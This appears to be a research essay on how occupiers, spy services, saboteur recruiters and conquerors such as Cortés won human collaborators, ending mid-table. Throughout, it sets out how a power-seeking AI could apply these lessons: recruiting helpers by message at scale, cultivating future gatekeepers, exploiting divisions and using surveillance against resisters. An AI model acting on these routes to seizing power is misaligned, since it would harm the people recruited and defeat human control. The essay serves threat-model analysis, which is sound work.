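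These officials' courage doesn't show how common refusal was, because Petruniok chose cases in which Russia had persecuted someone and left out people whom Ukraine was investigating for treason or collaboration.

The people who took the posts are better evidence that Russia was short of competent volunteers. In Chornobaivka, the director of a bus station replaced the village head. In Hornostaivka, five people without the necessary experience ran the district administration between August 2022 and October 2023. One was an electrician who had served a sentence for murder and rape, two were Russian citizens, and another was the bus station director from Chornobaivka. Political belief probably played a larger part in Kyrylivka, where the job went to Kateryna Umanets. She had led the local branch of a small pro-Russian party until 2016 and moved to Moscow after Ukraine opened a criminal case against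 her. But the post also gave her power, so even her motive is uncertain.

The pressure often began with a request that looked harmless, when Russian soldiers asked local leaders to hand out Russian food parcels to people who needed them. Petruniok sees this as a loyalty test, because the soldiers marked those who refused for further pressure. After one leader in the Kharkiv region refused, an officer told the residents that their head didn't want to deal with humanitarian aid. Lyudmila Vakulenko, a village head, didn't have to weigh her neighbours' hunger when a Russian "handler" offered her money for her work. She told The Insider that if she had taken it, she "wouldn't be able to get clean". The head of the local emergency service refused too, but some of her employees kept working after the Russian flag replaced the Ukrainian one.

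People who refused at first could also give in over time. The Kyiv Independent's *What I realized about life under Russian occupation as a war crimes researcher* describes people in the Kherson region who refused to work under the occupation authorities until their salaries from Kyiv stopped and the occupation became entrenched. *They Came to ‘Liberate’ Us and Left Us with Nothing* (Friedrich, 2024) finds that the longer an occupation lasts, the harder it is to avoid anything that could count as collaboration. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has convicted people for fairly ordinary work, including a vet who took an administrative post.

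In the BBC's *Silent acts of resistance and fear under Russian occupation in Ukraine*, a resident of Mariupol says that people there now need Russian citizenship to work, study or get urgent medical help. Taking a Russian passport under these conditions is very weak evidence of loyalty. An AI that controlled wages or medical records could create the same kind of dependence without soldiers.

Quiet compromise has since become harder. Hedenskog (2026) finds in *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine* that Russia has replaced a patchwork of local arrangements with a more uniform system. Residents also face digital surveillance that leaves them open to blackmail, according to CSIS's *Thresholds of Survival*. Even so, the researcher Serhii Danylov estimates that Russia needed three and a half years to consolidate its hold on the occupied parts of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, instead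 of the nine months it had expected. By his account, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Children informing on parents, teachers beaten, collaborators later jailed*, Russia did so by using systematic violence, recruiting children as spies, creating fake networks of informers and eventually bringing in people from Russia.

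## How spies, informers and saboteurs are recruited

An intelligence service working in a country it doesn't control has to win people over one at a time, whereas an occupier can put pressure on a whole town. But the service may need only a few recruits. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to trade some information for $50,000. He meant to do this only once. Victor Cherkashin, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, paid him and told him that the KGB's main concern was his safety, but that it couldn't protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union and gave him the list.

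A survey of how loyal Americans were could not have predicted this, because the damage depended on one man's job. The former guerrillas who informed in Barrancabermeja showed that resistance groups are vulnerable in the same way, because members often know one another's names and hiding places. People who organised against a power-seeking AI would face the same danger from any member who secretly worked for it.

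### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

Intelligence officers have long summed up the reasons for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Burkett argues that this summary is too simple. Ames's story comes from the same article.

Explanations of why people spy have changed over time. During the Second World War, the American intelligence service mostly appealed to the patriotism of people under occupation, and its training notes warned officers in capital letters not to try to buy anyone. By the Cold War, people thought first of money. Ames seems to fit that explanation, since the Soviets paid him an estimated $2.7 million. He earned less than $70,000 a year from the CIA but bought a house for over $500,000 in cash and drove to work in a $40,000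 Jaguar. His spending helped investigators find him.

Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction and took no salary, while her American employers promoted her and gave her awards. Ego often takes the form of resentment, as with an officer passed over for promotion.

Burkett thinks coercion produces the worst agents. They are angry and do only enough to avoid punishment, and some turn on the officer who controls them. CIA training discourages coercion.

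Burkett's main objection to MICE is that it explains why people start spying better than why they continue for decades. Ames needed money when he went to the embassy, but he planned only one sale. He named nearly every agent after Cherkashin told him that this would help keep him safe. Burkett prefers to explain recruitment through six tendencies that the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified in ordinary life. People return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, try to stay consistent with what they have said or done, agree with people they like, and copy others.

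The desire to be consistent can lead people from small admissions to much larger ones. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean interrogators persuaded some captured American airmen to say on film that they had dropped germ bombs. According to the research Burkett cites, the interrogators first had prisoners admit publicly that life in the United States wasn't perfect, then write about this, expand on it and defend it. They didn't use torture or rewards to get the statements. Some prisoners came to believe, at least for a time, that they really had committed war crimes.

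Burkett also reinterprets the case of Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the CIA from 1953 and needed money to support a wife and a mistress. Popov's American handler reminded him strongly of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime.

These stories were chosen after the fact, and Cialdini's experiments tested small requests rather than treason. Burkett offers no set of cases in which the six tendencies predict who will spy and MICE doesn't. Still, if he is right that personal influence matters so much, the people at risk include many who aren't in debt, angry or disloyal when first approached. An AI that was good at building relationships could then also recruit many people with no obvious reason to betray their employer.

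### Americans who spied

The US defence department has collected data on American spies for decades through a research centre called PERSEREC. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. They include some who defected or died before trial, and others who escaped conviction despite clear evidence. Herbig groups them by when they began offending.

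| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | about half | 64% | 59% |
| Passed information to somebody | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance was the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
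| Coercion was the only or main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Most of these people volunteered rather than being recruited. About a quarter of the volunteers in the latest group telephoned or walked into an embassy, although newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watches embassies for such contacts. Eight people made contact over the internet. Among those recruited since 1990, 30% were recruited by a friend and 11% by a relative. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of all the Americans who began spying after 1990.

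Volunteers are the most common source of spies, but they have to know whom to approach. An AI that hid its aims would therefore get no volunteers unless people guessed what it wanted. An AI known to be seeking power could receive offers from anyone able to send it a message.

Spying pays badly. Only four of the 209 are known to have made a million dollars or more, and none of them began after 1990. A high share received nothing, but across the three groups, about half of the unpaid people were caught before they could pass on any information. Another quarter were helping a country or cause and didn't ask for money. The high share of unpaid people therefore doesn't mean that most spies work for free.

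Money was a less common main motive after 1990 than in the 1980s, while loyalty to another country or cause became nearly twice as common. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep their foreign ties, and that more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs. She also points out that the later data cover more kinds of offence. In the 1980s group, 95% had committed classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. Since 1990 the figure has been 78%, and the rest include people who leaked secrets to journalists or broke export laws. People who leak to journalists are unlikely to expect payment, so part of the change in motives comes from the wider range of offences counted.

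Herbig's coders also had to judge which of a person's motives came first, using press reports, books and court records instead of interviews. Burkett, citing PERSEREC's 2008 report, says that money motivated 47% of the earliest group and 74% of the 1980s group, but the figures in the later report are 44% and 63%. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The finding that people often have several motives is more reliable. Coders found a single motive for about two-thirds of the earliest group but only a third of the latest. This supports Burkett's complaint about simple labels, though fuller press coverage of recent cases could also explain the drop.

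The near absence of coercion is more convincing, because defendants have a strong incentive to claim that someone forced them. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980.

The first step into spying can be small, as one of Herbig's longer case studies shows. In the late 1990s James Fondren had recently retired from the US Air Force and was trying to start a consulting business. At his country club in Louisiana he met Tai Shen Kuo, who owned a furniture shop and did business in China. Kuo suggested that Fondren write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, whom Kuo described as an academic but who worked for the Chinese government. Fondren never found another client, and he earned between $800 and $1,500 for each paper.

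In 2001 Fondren went back to work for the US military and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing papers, some of which now contained classified information. Kuo told him the papers were going to officials in Taiwan, but Herbig doubts that Fondren believed this, because Fondren had met the contact in China and exchanged dozens of emails with him.

Fondren was a retired officer with no current access to secrets when Kuo first hired him. A check on who was approaching people in sensitive posts would have missed the start of their relationship. An AI could similarly cultivate students or consultants who might become gatekeepers years later, and it would lose very little on each one who didn't.

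### The spies nobody caught

All of these findings describe people who were eventually discovered. Herbig has no doubt that there are other cases, some that the government has kept secret and some that nobody has found. Nobody knows how many there are or whether they resemble the 209.

Spies who are caught probably differ in some ways from those who aren't. Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection, so a spy who visits a watched embassy or confides in a friend is more likely to enter the data. Unexplained wealth can also give a spy away, and someone like Montes, who took no salary from Cuba, leaves less evidence of this kind than someone like Ames. Money may therefore be a more common motive among caught spies than among spies in general.

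Clumsiness can affect the figures, as in the 1980s group, which includes many young, low-ranking servicemen who tried to sell something and usually failed. The authorities intercepted 39% of the group before they passed anything on. A study of successful spies from the same decade might have found older people with other motives.

The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, could be partly due to incomplete data. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015. The data also leave out anyone who began in 1995 and is still undetected. The authorities have had decades longer to find spies from the early Cold War, and PERSEREC was still adding some of those spies to the data after 2008.

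Ames's list is rare evidence about spies whom a government had mostly failed to catch. In early 1985, a KGB study of captured traitors' motives would presumably have left out most of the people he was about to name.

The data also can't show how many people would agree to spy if asked. The 209 cases amount to about three a year, but nobody has counted the Americans who refused an approach, or those who would have agreed but were never asked.

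### Informers by the hundred thousand

A service that controls the country can recruit on a much larger scale. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 189,000 informers, or one for every 89 citizens, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi's archive. About 620,000 people informed for it at some point between 1950 and 1989. Informers cooperated for six to ten years on average, or longer, so most did more than denounce someone once in anger.

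The Stasi also had at least 3,000 informers in West Germany in 1989, or roughly one for every 20,000 of its about 62 million people. It had more than two hundred times as many informers per head in East Germany, which it controlled, although people in both countries spoke the same language. Some of this gap arose because the Stasi watched almost all of East German society but looked mainly for scientific and technical secrets in the West. The rest fits Kalyvas's finding that cooperation increases with control.

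Even the East German rate measures how many informers the Stasi chose to run, not how many people would have agreed to inform. The Stasi selected and vetted its informers, and expanded the network in times of crisis, such as the months before the Berlin Wall was built. It also sought recruits among the people most likely to accept. About one in twenty members of the ruling party was an informer. Party members made up over half of all informers, so the rate among everyone else was below one in 150.

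The Stasi most valued informers who worked on people it suspected of being enemies, but only about 3,900 informers were in this category. Most of the others reported on things like workplaces and the public mood. An AI that could read people's messages might have little use for this larger group, but it could still benefit from the few informers whom a dissident would trust in person.

DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) attributes the figure of 189,000 to a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who found that political ideals were the main motive, money played a minor role, and blackmail was rare. This is almost the reverse of the picture of American spies in the 1980s, but the comparison isn't fair. Unlike Americans who betrayed their government by spying for Moscow, East German informers were helping their own and could think of it as a civic duty. They also had good reason to describe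 their motives as idealistic to an officer of a communist state, and many were rising in society.

Drumbl and Hola give a less flattering account of informers in neighbouring Czechoslovakia. In *Collaboration Under Communism*, they interpret many acts of informing as opportunism, or as attempts to get along in a system where everybody dealt with the police sooner or later. People informed because they were jealous, wanted something or found it convenient. Some of what the police learned was ordinary conversation.

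Both accounts could be right. Somebody might agree to work for the Stasi because he believed in socialism, and then use a report to hurt a colleague he disliked. If so, an AI in control of a country could recruit informers without converting them to its cause. It would only need to give people a respectable reason to inform and a way to harm a rival or gain an advantage by doing so.

### Saboteurs hired online

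Russia's recruitment of strangers over the internet is the closest recent parallel to an AI that hires helpers. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia still uses professional spies, but it now gives much of the work to people it finds online, many of them through the messaging app Telegram. These recruits may never meet the person who gives them orders, and they have few ways to check who that person is.

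*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes an attack in London in March 2024. Three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse on an industrial estate and filmed it. The warehouse held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. They were working for Dylan Earl, who was about twenty and in contact with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary organisation. British investigators concluded that the three who lit the fire didn't know they were working for Russia.

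The fullest count for Europe, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC, lists 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026 (ICCT, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, 2026). Poland had the most, with 31, followed by France with 20. The true number is probably higher, because investigators often establish Russia's role only much later. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but authorities there rarely identify who was responsible.

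ICCT and GLOBSEC identified 172 people who took part in these incidents. About 95% were ordinary citizens with no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and about half had travelled to the target country just for the operation. Ukraine's figures come from its security service (the SBU) and prosecutors.

| | Rest of Europe | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 172 identified, 2022 to early 2026 | over 700 arrested, spring 2024 to June 2025 |
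| Under 18 | 6% | about 25% |
| Previous criminal record | 26% | 7% |
| Usual motive | money | money, with blackmail and threats against some minors |
| Knew whom they served | nearly all of the 26 pro-Kremlin recruits, but many others did not | most |

The Ukrainian arrest figures appear in The New Times' *FT: FSB recruited 175 teenagers for sabotage in Ukraine* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times article. The figure of 7% with earlier convictions comes from IMI, a Ukrainian media organisation that quoted the SBU in April 2025. The SBU also classed 55% of exposed recruits as unemployed and 22% as minors, and said recruiters also looked for people addicted to drugs, alcohol or gambling.

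The numbers have grown since. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) reports that Russia recruited 365 Ukrainian minors between 2024 and 2026, just over 26% of everyone it recruited, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. But prosecutors have named only 45 minors as suspects since the invasion began, so the SBU's count must include many who never became suspects. The SBU's figures also call for some caution because it is fighting Russia and trying to frighten people away from these jobs.

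The two columns may differ partly because different people were available to recruit. In Ukraine, recruiters could reach large numbers of teenagers through social media and online games. They sometimes told them they were too young to be punished, but criminal responsibility for some of these offences begins at 14. Elsewhere in Europe, many of the recruits came from prisons and football hooligan groups.

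Pay was low for most people. Those who travelled to carry out an attack usually received a few hundred euros. ICCT found an offer of £100 for a video of vandalism at a British mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small sum and then raised the danger and the pay. DW's *The enemy within* (2025), in which a 16-year-old from Kharkiv tells his story, describes an escalation from graffiti to bomb-making.

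ICCT also found that "single-use" agents rarely work alone. About 90% of the people in its data acted with at least one other person, and friends did much of the recruiting among the young. An employer that recruits one person may therefore get several more without persuading them itself.

Shared beliefs mattered for a minority. ICCT identified 26 people, or 15%, who clearly supported the Kremlin. Some had volunteered, like most American spies. Russia often paid them several thousand euros, arguably because they were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks. ICCT puts Earl's group in this category and says the group approached Russian intelligence, but Sahuquillo writes that Wagner contacted Earl through Telegram.

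### What the recruits knew

Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo that Russia now relies more on collaborators whom it recruits "blindly". Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), about an investigation by European public broadcasters, likewise reports that these recruits receive single tasks and often do not fully know whom they serve. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of collaborators across Europe who are recruited blindly.

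Recruiters have sometimes pretended to represent a cause their targets would accept. After riots in Britain in 2024, Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as far-right groups and encouraged attacks on mosques. In another case, after a hired arsonist failed to burn down a house, the handlers advertised a reward in a white supremacist group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Babel's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation* reports that Russian agents in Ukraine posed as Ukrainian officials to get children to commit sabotage, supposedly on Ukraine's behalf. Some teenagers thought they were playing a "quest" that involved visiting and photographing places. The SBU says Russia used the pictures for air strikes on Kharkiv.

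In the most extreme deceptions, people carry bombs without realising that they are meant to die. The New Times reports that Russia has increasingly used teenagers this way.

These people differed in how much they knew about what they were doing. Someone playing a game didn't know he was doing harm. The three in London knew arson was a crime, but not whose interests it served. Most of those arrested in Ukraine carried out their tasks knowingly, while Ukraine was at war with the country paying them.

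Exposing the employer would therefore have stopped only some recruits. A teenager who believes he is helping Ukraine has good reason to refuse once he learns who he is really working for. An arsonist who has asked no questions about an anonymous customer may not care whether the customer is a gang, a foreign government or an AI. Public hostility to AI would do little to stop people like him, although it might make his neighbours more likely to report him.

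Many people do refuse. By April 2025 Ukrainians had used a chatbot to send the SBU more than 5,000 reports of attempted recruitment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). The SBU had detained just over 600 people for involvement by then. The ratio of about eight reports to each detention isn't a refusal rate, because several reports could concern the same recruiter, many people must have ignored an offer without reporting it, and some of those who accepted haven't been caught.

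The reports come from a country at war whose government was campaigning against this kind of recruitment. People may be slower to report an odd job offer where nobody has warned them about such offers.

### Unreliable and replaceable

Amateur recruits make mistakes. In September 2024, Russian military intelligence organised two attempts to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine. For the second, a Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain but failed to set the equipment alight. The organisers also sent a Cuban to assess the damage, which suggests they didn't trust their recruits' reports. In London, the arsonists' video served as evidence that they had done the job.

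Recruits have reason to distrust their employers too. The SBU, or SSU in English, describes eight arsonists, four of them aged 14 to 16, who answered advertisements for "easy money". They did not receive the promised payment, and the police came to see them. A person who works for strangers cannot enforce a bargain, and once he has committed a crime he can hardly complain to the authorities.

Agents controlled mainly through money can also give worse information. Burkett quotes a former American operations officer who had often seen colleagues cut off an agent's pay to enforce discipline. This could turn a committed agent into one who worked only for the money and whose reports were often unreliable. Even willing agents burn out under the strain of a double life, and they may make so many mistakes that the officer has to stop using them.

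Russia has still caused damage. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that 89 of the first 110 incidents in the ICCT and GLOBSEC data succeeded and that the authorities foiled 21. The real success rate was probably lower than this 81%, because plots that collapse when a recruit loses his nerve may go unnoticed. "Success" also covers anything from graffiti to a destroyed warehouse.

Russia can tolerate unreliable recruits because it can replace them, and a single recruiter may be enough to find many. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* (2026) describes a Cuban-born dance teacher who found at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) reports that recruiters in Ukraine also look for people in job and drug channels, and sometimes win them over through personal relationships. Most of this work is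 writing messages, which an AI could do with thousands of people at once, in any language.

An AI that hired people this way could get a warehouse burned or a building photographed, but it would have much more trouble getting a stranger into a guarded data centre. It would need somebody who already had access, and it couldn't treat that person as disposable, because a single employee who reported its approach could alert all the others.

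## How conquerors divided their opponents

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In May 1521 he began the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, according to the figures Kokotajlo uses. At most about one soldier in eighty was Spanish. Cortés got nearly his whole army through agreements with cities that were hostile to Aztec rule, rather than by recruiting people one at a time as a spymaster does.

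Cortés had come close to defeat. On his first visit to Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. The Spanish governor then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, because the expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. When he returned to the capital, its people were rising against his men, and the Spaniards fled at night with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state to the east, and from there Cortés launched a general uprising. Some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to stay neutral, and some joined him and later left.

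Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and is busy with internal quarrels. Its technology and diplomacy have to be better than its opponents', but not by much. To show that weapons alone can't explain the Spanish conquest of Mexico, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts the warriors would have succeeded, although they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands.

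Another possible reason the 500 warriors would have failed is that neighbouring cities would have had old reasons to fear the city they came from. The Spaniards had no such history with anyone. An AI would also come from outside existing human quarrels, which might make it an acceptable partner to people who would never accept one another.

### What the allies wanted

Tlaxcala was Cortés's most important ally. In September 1519 its forces and the Otomi people of its northern frontier fought the Spaniards, before its leaders decided to join them against the Aztecs, an old enemy. According to Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, the Tlaxcalans then contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to. Tlaxcala had kept out of the Aztec empire for decades, so it had no Aztec ruler to rebel against,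 although Kokotajlo calls it a city that was thinking about rebelling.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Restall disputes the belief that a few Spaniards brought down great empires by themselves. He writes that "Native American identity was highly localized" (quoted in SuperSummary's guide to the book). Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, explains that Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, because many local leaders made the alliances themselves. Dyck also reviews a history by Stefan Rinke, who treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

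This partly answers a question that puzzled Kokotajlo, which is why no ambitious local ruler became dominant by playing the Spaniards off against each other, since they were divided too. Tlaxcala's leaders did use the Spaniards to destroy their main rival, but they did not become dominant themselves.

Carballo thinks the Tlaxcalans misjudged what kind of power they were helping. A Mesoamerican city-state that won a war usually wanted dominance and taxes, and left the loser's politics, religion and economy alone. Given the conquests they knew about, it was reasonable for the Tlaxcalans to expect the same from Spain, but Spain was beginning to rule its conquests directly. People weighing an offer from an AI would probably also reason from the powers they knew, such as companies that want customers and governments that want taxpayers. They might therefore assume that the AI would keep needing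 them.

### Disease and failed expeditions

Smallpox reached Mexico in the middle of the war and killed people on all sides. In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall says disease, native disunity and Spanish steel together largely explain the conquests. He thinks expeditions like Cortés's would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Steel swords kept the Spaniards alive long enough for their allies to rescue them, while epidemics disrupted their opponents' defences.

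After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He gives some of his reasons in a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. The epidemic also struck Tlaxcala and killed several prominent people there, and Cortés had controlled Mexico for some months before it arrived. Kokotajlo put the chance that Cortés would have won without the epidemic at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%.

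That is a wide range, and his evidence for it came from the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott. Dyck writes that writers in Prescott's tradition treated European men as the main actors and indigenous peoples as secondary. Such a book probably makes Cortés look less dependent on luck than he was.

Restall and Kokotajlo also disagree about how often such conquests failed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases, arguing that the conquistadors took the two largest empires in the Americas and had few failures. Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, citing early attempts to conquer Yucatán, campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca and a journey into Amazonia. Both could be right, since Kokotajlo is counting empires and Restall is counting expeditions. Restall's count is the better guide to whether a single attempt by one AI would succeed. But if many AI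 systems could each make an attempt, a low success rate would be less reassuring.

Kokotajlo's third case had no plague or civil war. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons. Local allies were also crucial to him. But he wanted only ports, and a commenter on the follow-up post called the Portuguese a very minor power in the region.

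The same commenter argued that Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, succeeded because they attacked fairly new and very unpopular empires. The Maya, who were already fragmented, held out better. An invader can find allies among the subjects of a hated empire and has a single capital to capture, but may have neither advantage against scattered independent towns.

### What the allies received

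In return for their help, Tlaxcala's people secured partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. They kept fighting in Spanish wars of conquest, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Spain still needed soldiers, which may be one reason it honoured part of the bargain.

Rinke finds that some of the peoples who had fought the Aztecs lived better afterwards, but only briefly. Many indigenous allies froze to death or died of thirst on later marches. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish eventually broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

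To preserve their privileges, the Tlaxcalans had to keep reminding Spain of what they had done. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of mixed ancestry, sailed to Spain to present King Philip II with a history that portrayed the Tlaxcalans as always loyal. Its picture of the first meeting with Cortés shows local people giving him turkeys and other food. The Huamantla Map, which Otomi artists painted later that century, shows Spanish horsemen beheading people.

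Accounts of how willingly people served a conqueror depend a good deal on who won. Europeans who had helped Germany had good reason to play down their collaboration after 1945. The Tlaxcalans were still ruled by Spain, the power they had helped, so they had reason to exaggerate their collaboration and leave out their resistance.

### British India

In 1972, Ronald Robinson, a British historian of empire, turned observations like these into a general theory. He argued that local collaborators helped to create empires, kept them running and eventually helped to end them, whereas earlier theories had explained empires by events in Europe. *Informal Empire* describes collaboration as what made empire work, both formal and informal (controlling a country without annexing it).

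British India shows how few people a foreign ruler might need to send. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service, the corps of senior administrators, had roughly a thousand members, nearly all of them British, or about one for every 300,000 inhabitants. Occupied France had one German for every 5,300 inhabitants, but that figure included ordinary policemen, whereas in India the clerks and constables below the senior officials were mostly Indian.

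Britain ruled India with a mostly Indian army. Before the rebellion of 1857, Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by at least five to one. Much of the Bengal army then rebelled, and the British defeated it with the help of other Indian troops. Afterwards they reduced the ratio to about two to one, which made their rule safer but more expensive.

The historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper observe that empires "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors" (quoted in Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, *Cooperation and Empire*). Empires therefore had to use the skills and authority of the people they conquered. An AI could fill these posts with copies of itself, but it would still lack the authority that local rulers and judges already have.

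Some of these relationships began with the foreigners as the junior partner. In the late eighteenth century the Nizam, who ruled the large southern Indian state of Hyderabad, regarded the first British representatives as possible clients or, at best, auxiliaries. They had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic customs at his court, and he would cooperate only if they supplied troops he could use against his Indian enemies. As in Tlaxcala, a ruler with rivals enlisted a foreign force that seemed useful and manageable.

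Learning what the British would do might have changed the Nizam's mind, but some people who served the British already knew. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal empire and the rulers of Bengal as officials, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He wrote that the corruption of the East India Company, the trading company that had taken over Bengal, was draining the province's wealth, and he was convinced that the British would remain ignorant of Indian customs and principles of government. Bührer and colleagues prefer the word "cooperation" for most dealings between Indians and the British, because "collaboration" suggests treason to a nation that didn't yet exist. They reserve "collaboration" for people like Khan, who voluntarily served a power they knew would destroy the existing order.

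Bührer and colleagues also think that Robinson focused too much on elites and drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to compel it, and they often used coercion to obtain statements of consent from local leaders. But they needed people to carry out this coercion, and in India these were usually Indian soldiers or policemen.

The rewards could last for generations. According to a book extract in ThePrint, British rule would have been impossible without rich and powerful Indians, and many of their descendants still enjoy the privileges their ancestors earned. A person deciding whether to help an AI could point to these families, who benefited from collaborating, as easily as to the men who died on the marches in Mexico.

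### Sharing the gains with one group

Cortés and the British found existing divisions, but a ruler can also create them by taking from one group and giving part of the proceeds to another. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. He treats keeping a ruler within limits as a coordination problem among citizens. They could stop the ruler by acting together, but they differ in what they stand to lose, which makes it hard to agree on when to act.

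Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, built a laboratory version with a leader and two subjects. The leader can leave both subjects alone, take from both, or take from one and share with the other. The subjects then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the leader. A challenge always costs the challenger something and succeeds only if both subjects join in.

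When the leader takes from one subject, that subject loses 6 points and the leader gains only 3, because half of what he takes is destroyed. To divide the subjects, he gives 1 of his 3 points to the other, favoured subject and keeps 2. This brings him much less than the 6 points he would get by taking from both, but it is safer. Two victims would both gain by challenging him together, whereas a favoured subject who cares only about points never joins a challenge, and the victim knows this.

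If the game is played only once, selfish subjects have no way to counter this. Weingast emphasised that repetition could give them one, because a subject favoured in one round may be the victim in a later one, and so might help the current victim in return for help later. Cason and Mui point out that the leader can also use repetition, deterring favourites from challenging him by making any who do the next victim.

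The leaders in their experiments did this. They used divide and rule less often when the game was repeated than when it was played once, but still chose it at least half the time. In another version, Cason and Mui shuffled the subjects' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell which of them had challenged him. Favoured subjects then resisted significantly more often. Anonymity protected those who resisted, but an AI with good surveillance could take it away.

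Communication helped more than repetition did. When subjects could privately signal their intentions, the favoured subject's message mattered most, and it predicted joint resistance better than the record of earlier rounds did. Cason and Mui's *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when subjects could write freely instead of communicating in a more restricted way. In a further experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group, and the groups resisted no more often than individuals had.

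Subjects played these games for modest sums, and the leader couldn't arrest anyone or block messages. But the favoured subjects who challenged the leader gave up points to help a stranger, which a purely selfish player would never do, and a message was often enough to get subjects to act together.

The conquest of Peru shows how conquerors can benefit when their opponents don't communicate with each other. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He had interviewed Cortés before setting out, but the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Their emperor's retinue walked unarmed into an ambush, and his subjects then obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. News of the hostage-taking in Mexico might have prevented both mistakes.

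### How much unity is worth

Park and Tegmark use a mathematical model to quantify the value of unity. The model applies to any two sides, each of which can be split into parts.

Suppose the defenders have a total strength F, divided equally into m parts. Their opponents have s times as much, also divided equally, into n parts. Each battle is between one defending part, with strength F/m, and one opposing part, with strength sF/n. The opposing part is therefore r = sm/n times as strong as the defending part. Each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its strength in that battle, so the defenders win with probability 1/(1 + r).

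The war then works like a series of bets between two gamblers, each of whom stakes one coin at a time until somebody is broke. The defenders start with m coins and their opponents with n. The defenders' chance of winning the war is

q = (1 − r^m) / (1 − r^(m+n))

or m/(m + n) if r is exactly 1. The table works this out for opponents who are twice as strong overall (s = 2) and divided into ten parts (n = 10).

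| Defending parts (m) | Strength of a defending part compared with an opposing one | Chance of winning a battle | Chance of winning the war (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
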